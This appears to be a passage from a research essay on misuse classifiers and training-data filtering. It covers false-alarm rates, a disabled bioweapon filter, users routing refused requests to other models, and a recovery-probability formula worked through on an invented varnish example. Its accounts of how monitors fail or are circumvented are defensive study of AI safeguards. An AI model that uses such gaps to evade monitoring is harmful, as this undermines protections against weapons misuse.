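
### What current classifiers achieve

Developers have published several false alarm rates, all for classifiers that watch for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version that Anthropic described in 2025. The 0.05 per cent includes any queries that deserved refusal, so the false alarm rate was no higher. At this rate, the million requests in the example would produce 500 flags, of which at most ten (2 per cent) could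 be correct.

An average over all traffic hides large differences between subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the earlier version's false alarm rates on two sets of chemistry questions, one much harder than the other. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The table combines the figures from the three papers.

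| What the classifier read | Source | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All real traffic | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% |
| Ordinary coding requests | Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% |
| Easier chemistry questions | *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.5% |
| Harmless questions about computer security | Kramár and colleagues | 6.7% |
| Expert-level chemistry questions | *Constitutional Classifiers* | 26% |

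The rows are not strictly comparable because the systems and their thresholds differ. But both papers that tested two kinds of harmless material found far more false alarms on the kind closer to the hazardous subject. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry, which suggests that limited capability in chemistry caused part of the problem.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also missed 8.6 per cent of plainly worded attack requests. They chose its threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This weighting makes sense for a company with very few attackers among its users, but it means that security professionals get most false alarms.

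Detection has improved since then. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI trained on more than a million labelled passages. With its threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a language model that read the text. With one extra processor for the probe, the deployed model's output slowed by only 0.6 per cent.

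These figures probably overstate a little how well a monitor performs, because they leave out many of the borderline cases it has to classify in practice. A language model labelled the passages by working through a series of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabelled when the possible answers led to different verdicts.

None of this shows how well a monitor could detect a single link. A search for the additive's name might produce far fewer false alarms than any topic classifier, but it would miss a user who described the additive without naming it.

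### Blocking more than is necessary

A developer that considers a miss catastrophic can accept many false alarms. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. These included, as a safety margin, questions that were very likely harmless but hard to tell apart from dangerous ones.

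In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The new version let through many more everyday questions about health and education, but it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

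Sending flagged requests to a weaker model could also defeat a single-link filter. If the developer trained the weaker model before adopting the filter, that model may still give the additive's name to the users the monitor flagged. The developer has to remove the link from every model it offers or withdraw the older ones.

### Where nobody is watching

An open-weight model has no monitor, so this rule does not apply to it. A developer also cannot see what a user types into another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an online service for life scientists that used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The service's operator added a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

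In another case from the report, someone working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system, but the finished system ran on a different model on local computers. Banning the account ended Claude's help with the programming but did not affect the system already in use.

Even a company that runs its own models can fail to monitor all of their use. Anthropic deliberately exempts some users from blocking, but its August 2026 risk report disclosed a much larger, unintended gap. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used to give feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Outside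 companies had vetted these people, many of them poorly.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Logging alone would have let investigators find suspicious conversations quickly. Instead, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have a newer model read every message people had sent.

That review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. So about 95 per cent of the flagged transcripts had a known source inside the company or its testing programme, as one would expect when real attackers are rare.

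The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of other gaps like this one. A filter avoids this weakness because if the model lacks the additive's name, no setting can restore it, and a contractor using an unmonitored version would still have to find the name elsewhere. But when the monitor is off, the reason for choosing the additive over another link no longer applies, and the filter offers little protection if a single search would reveal the name.

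### When scientists supply the same link

People with good reasons may type exactly what a dangerous user would, which is the harder problem. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

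In the first of these cases, the monitor blocked a request for help with a grant application, which prompted a wider investigation. In the second, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher on older models that could offer only limited help. The monitor did not block the third, because the research was dual-use and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two, which involved venoms and toxins, also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was intentional, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were designing new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

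Anthropic was suspicious mostly because of the context. One project was to take place at a military institute. Several users had hidden their location or identity, and one asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in progress reports. The researchers' intent is still uncertain, since a scientist in a country without access to Claude has an ordinary reason to hide their location. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

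OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a biology model is available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners working on beneficial uses.

Verifying users can also make a link more suitable for monitoring. Suppose that 1,000 of the million requests mention the additive innocently, and that 990 of those come from conservators. If the conservators move to verified accounts with their own rules, only ten innocent mentions remain in everyone else's requests. The false alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, and the share of the monitor's flags that are correct rises from less than one in a hundred to about half.

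This works only if the developer can verify nearly all the innocent users who mention the link. If a tenth of the conservators never apply, their 99 requests are still flagged, and fewer than 10 per cent of flags are correct. Verification is also weak evidence of good intentions when the concern is the institution. In Anthropic's second case, the researcher worked at what appeared to be a credible institution, and Anthropic still could not tell what the work was ultimately for.

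## How can the criteria be combined into one choice?

Each of the four rules covers only one way a user can recover a removed link. To account for all of these ways together, a developer can estimate the overall chance that a user would recover each candidate link and compare the estimates.

### A formula for the recovery chance

A violin maker fails to recover a link only if all three routes fail: missed copies, inference, and finding the link and getting it past the monitor. This gives the formula:

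recovery chance = 1 − (1 − l)(1 − a)(1 − f(1 − m))

- l is the chance that missed copies teach the model the link.
- a is the chance that the model infers it.
- f is the chance that the user finds it, using the filtered model and any other tool available.
- m is the chance that a monitor catches it when the user supplies it.

The formula is valid only if the routes succeed or fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same product rule to layers of computer security, and notes that the result needs correcting when the layers are not independent. The formula also requires that the task fails without the link and that an unfiltered model would have supplied the link.

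The table gives invented values for the varnish chain.

| Link | l | a | f | m | Useful text lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin (W) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| Temperature (X) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Technique (Y) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Additive (Z) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2% |

The resin has hardly any copies for the filter to miss, but its page is easy to find, and the model might pick the right resin out of a catalogue. The additive's name appears on many pages in several languages, so the filter may well miss some. For the additive, a is the chance that the model suggests a common substance that works just as well.

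For the temperature, the chance that the model doesn't learn it from missed copies is 0.80, and the chance that the model doesn't infer it is 0.95. The chance that the violin maker finds the temperature and gets it past the monitor is 0.60 × 0.70, or 0.42, so that route fails with probability 0.58. The chance that all three routes fail is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.58, or 0.44, so the chance of recovery is 0.56.

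The next table gives the results for all four links. With open weights, m is zero. The last two columns assume a model that reasons better, which raises a to 0.80 for the resin, 0.10 for the temperature, 0.80 for the technique and 0.70 for the additive.

| Link removed | With a monitor | Open weights | Better reasoner, with a monitor | Better reasoner, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin (W) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
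| Temperature (X) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Technique (Y) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Additive (Z) | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

### Which link to remove

With a monitor, the technique is the best link to remove, narrowly ahead of the additive and the temperature. The resin is a much worse choice. Even a filter that caught every copy would lower the recovery chance only from 0.79 to 0.78, because the model could still guess the resin and the violin maker could still look it up.

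A better filter would help far more with the additive. Cutting l from 0.30 to 0.10 would lower the additive's recovery chance from 0.53 to 0.40, making it the best link to remove. Before choosing a link, a developer should therefore check whether it can close the easiest remaining route to each one with little effort.

If the model's weights are open, the additive goes from the second-best link to remove to the worst. The case for removing the technique stays almost the same, because few people can find it and the monitor rarely caught those who did.

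With better reasoning, the technique's recovery chance rises to 0.84 while the temperature's barely changes, so the temperature becomes the best link to remove in both settings. For a monitored model, choosing the temperature from the start adds little risk, since its recovery chance today is only 0.05 higher than the technique's. The choice is harder for an open-weight model, because the temperature is worse by 0.18 today but better by about 0.13 later. The later figures probably deserve more weight, because the developer cannot recall the model and users can give its answers to a stronger model.

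Small errors in estimating a can also change the ranking. With a monitor, the additive ranks above the technique if the technique's a is above about 0.43 instead of 0.40, and the temperature ranks above the technique if that value is above about 0.46. Hardly any developer could estimate a that precisely, so the three links are effectively tied. With open weights, the technique stays ahead until its a reaches about 0.62. The formula is more useful for ruling out poor choices, such as the additive in an open-weight model, than for separating close ones.

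### Why protection per unit of text lost is misleading

It may seem sensible to choose the link that gives the most protection for each bit of useful text lost. If protection means one minus the recovery chance, the figures with a monitor are:

| Link removed | Protection | Useful text lost | Protection per percentage point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin (W) | 0.21 | 0.1% | 2.1 |
| Temperature (X) | 0.44 | 1% | 0.4 |
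| Technique (Y) | 0.49 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Additive (Z) | 0.47 | 2% | 0.2 |

This measure puts the resin far ahead, although removing it protects the least and the violin maker would recover it nearly four times out of five. Ratios like this make sense for something a buyer can keep buying, such as hours of a security guard's time. But a developer can remove the resin only once, and the small downside of removing it does not make up for the weak protection.

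A better method is for the developer to set a limit on how much useful text can be lost, then pick the link whose removal gives the most protection within that limit. With a limit of 0.5 per cent or more, that link is the technique. The developer can instead set a maximum chance of recovery and choose the link that meets it with the least loss of useful text. Wang, Niu and colleagues do something similar when they look for the cheapest cut set.

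The share of text removed is a crude measure of how much useful knowledge a model loses, and it depends heavily on whether the filter deletes whole documents or only words, as Rathi and Radford did. The loss may also fall mostly on closely related knowledge. When Wu and colleagues used a simple unlearning method to remove one family relationship and most of the facts that implied it, two Llama models kept more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the other family relationships. A developer should measure the loss for conservators and furniture restorers separately, since an average over all users would hide it.

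### Removing two links

If a developer removes two links, the violin maker needs to recover both. If the two recoveries are independent, the chance of recovering both is the product of the separate chances. The last column assumes that the two filters delete different text.

| Links removed | With a monitor | Open weights | Useful text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin and temperature (W, X) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.1% |
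| Resin and technique (W, Y) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.6% |
| Resin and additive (W, Z) | 0.42 | 0.82 | 2.1% |
| Temperature and technique (X, Y) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.5% |
| Temperature and additive (X, Z) | 0.30 | 0.66 | 3% |
| Technique and additive (Y, Z) | 0.27 | 0.49 | 2.5% |

With a monitor, removing the technique and the additive works slightly better than removing any other pair. Removing the temperature and the technique works nearly as well, loses less text and protects much better without a monitor. That makes it the safer choice even for a monitored model, since the monitor might fail or someone might steal the weights. It also works better against the stronger reasoner, with a recovery chance of 0.49 instead of 0.67 when the monitor is on.

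The best case for removing the resin, the rarest link, is as an addition to the technique. It is a poor link to remove alone, but removing it along with the technique lowers the recovery chance from 0.51 to 0.40 with a monitor, or to 0.44 without one, and removes only another 0.1 per cent of the text.

Targeting more links can make the removal less thorough. When Wang, Niu and colleagues tried to unlearn 200 facts instead of 50, their average score for weakening the supporting routes fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They suspect that their search missed more of the routes to the extra facts. They were changing a trained model, but a developer who filters training data could likewise have too little expert time for each link on a long list.

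### When independence fails

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with a combination of techniques that would all fail together only once in ten billion. The second figure holds only if the failures are independent.

With a monitor, the separate chances of recovering the temperature and the technique are 0.56 and 0.51. If the developer doesn't know how the two recoveries are related, the chance of recovering both could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.51. The formula gives 0.28, near the middle of that range. With open weights, the range for the technique and the additive is only 0.47 to 0.51 because almost everyone recovers the additive, so the additive can't be a useful backup there, however the two recoveries are related.

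One document may restore both links. Suppose one violin maker in five finds an old workshop manual that gives both the temperature and the technique, and the other four recover the two links independently. If the chances of recovering each link, across all makers, stay at 0.56 and 0.51, the chance of recovering both rises from 0.28 to 0.34.

Two filters may also miss the same documents, such as pages in German, especially if one team built both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. It also cites a study that found the same problem in code written by twelve AI models. Combining five of the models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

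Independence can also fail in the developer's favour, because removing both links may make each harder to infer. Suppose the additive affects how fast the varnish dries, and the model can work out the technique only from the additive and a working additive only from the technique. The model can then infer one missing link from the other, but if the developer removes both, the violin maker has to recover one some other way first. With a monitor, the violin maker's chance of ending up with both falls from 0.27 to about 0.20.

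Differences in skill also matter within a single link, because people who are good at finding information may also be good at hiding it from a monitor. Suppose half of violin makers find the temperature 90 per cent of the time and the monitor catches them 10 per cent of the time, while the other half find it 30 per cent of the time and the monitor catches them 50 per cent of the time. The averages match the first table, but the true chance of recovery is 0.60 instead of 0.56. A developer can correct this by measuring m only among people who have found the link.

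### An experiment to test the choice

Researchers could test these predictions by training several models that each lack a different link of a harmless chain, plus one unfiltered model, and comparing how often people recover what is missing. A single varnish recipe would give too little evidence, so they might invent 200 recipes with four links each. Each filtered model could lack the first link for 50 recipes, the second for another 50, and so on, with the arrangement varied so that four models cover every link of every recipe. Differences between the models would then be less likely to distort the comparison.

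Because the researchers would write all the text, they would know where every copy of a link was. They could therefore open the routes in stages:

| Stage | Copies left in the training data | Can users search? | Is the monitor on? | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | No | Inference (a) |
| 2 | A known number | No | No | Inference and missed copies (a and l) |
| 3 | None | Yes | No | Inference and search (a and f) |
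| 4 | A known number | Yes | Yes | The full recovery chance |

The researchers could run the monitor on the conversations from the third stage to estimate m, then use the first three stages to predict the fourth. If the prediction was consistently wrong, the routes were not independent. They could also use additional models that each lacked two links to test whether recovering one link is independent of recovering the other.

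### Studies to build on

Several existing studies supply parts of this design. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) generates training text from a network of facts about invented people and places, so a model cannot have learned the facts beforehand. It also gives its imaginary experts some false beliefs by altering parts of the network. Researchers could plant wrong varnish recipes in the same way, so that users would have to decide which page to trust.

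The invented world would also need rules, so that a model could infer some links but not others. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, generated networks of facts from logical rules and trained small models from scratch on part of each network. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts that were absent from the training data but could be deduced from it. This is close to measuring *a*. In the varnish experiment, a rule could connect the resin to the temperature in half the recipes, and the temperature could be random in the rest.

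When Wang, Tan and colleagues trained models for a long time, the largest sometimes did worse on the unseen facts than smaller ones, apparently because they had fitted the training facts too closely. Researchers who tested only one model size, and only at the end of training, could mistake this for a sign that the link is hard to infer. The same team also estimates that a model can reason reliably over only about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, compared with an earlier estimate of 2 bits for memorised facts. The two figures measure information differently, but they suggest that a small model may store a set of facts long before it can reason well with them. A small-scale experiment could therefore understate a.

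The models in that study had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which would also understate a. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports that models could recall 97 per cent of single facts and still fail to combine them without written reasoning. Training on examples that combined facts helped models answer new questions about the people in those examples, but not about anyone else. The varnish experiment should therefore let models reason in writing and include complete worked recipes in the training text. Otherwise, a model might fail because it cannot combine links at all, regardless of which link is missing.

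Putting the remaining text in an existing model's prompt would cost less than training a model on it, but may miss inferences that a trained model would make. *Connecting the Dots* found that GPT-3.5 inferred hidden facts less well from up to 200 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on the full set. In three of the five tasks, the prompt was essentially no help. The researchers did not let GPT-3.5 reason in writing, and today's models can handle far longer prompts, so the shortcut may work better now. Anyone using it would still have to check the results against models trained on the same text.

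The closest precedent for the stages with search is *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset. It has two matching collections of more than 6,000 linked pages, one about real people and places and the other with invented names in their place. Both collections come with the same 1,200 questions, all of which require combining facts from several pages. Without any documents, models scored around 20 out of 100 on the real collection and almost zero on the invented one.

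Search raised both scores but did not remove the difference. Letting GPT-5-mini search once before answering widened the gap by 4 points, while letting it alternate between searching and reasoning narrowed it by about 5. When the researchers gave the models all the necessary pages mixed with irrelevant ones, they did at least as well in the invented world. Much of the disadvantage therefore came from difficulty finding the right pages rather than understanding them.

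This suggests that a model's background knowledge helps it search. Removing a whole topic may therefore lower f as well as the model's recall, whereas removing one link leaves the model with nearly everything it needs to search for that link. The comparison between the two should include this effect, which the experiment could test by adding a model with no knowledge of varnish.

Among tests that used a real filter, the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest. But they removed a whole topic, and they always supplied the right passage, which amounts to setting f to 1 and m to 0.

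The experiment would also need many participants to choose between the best two links, though a modest trial could identify a bad choice. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 40 independent attempts per link to distinguish the resin's recovery chance of 0.79 from the technique's 0.51, and about 1,500 per link to distinguish the temperature's 0.56 from the technique's 0.51.
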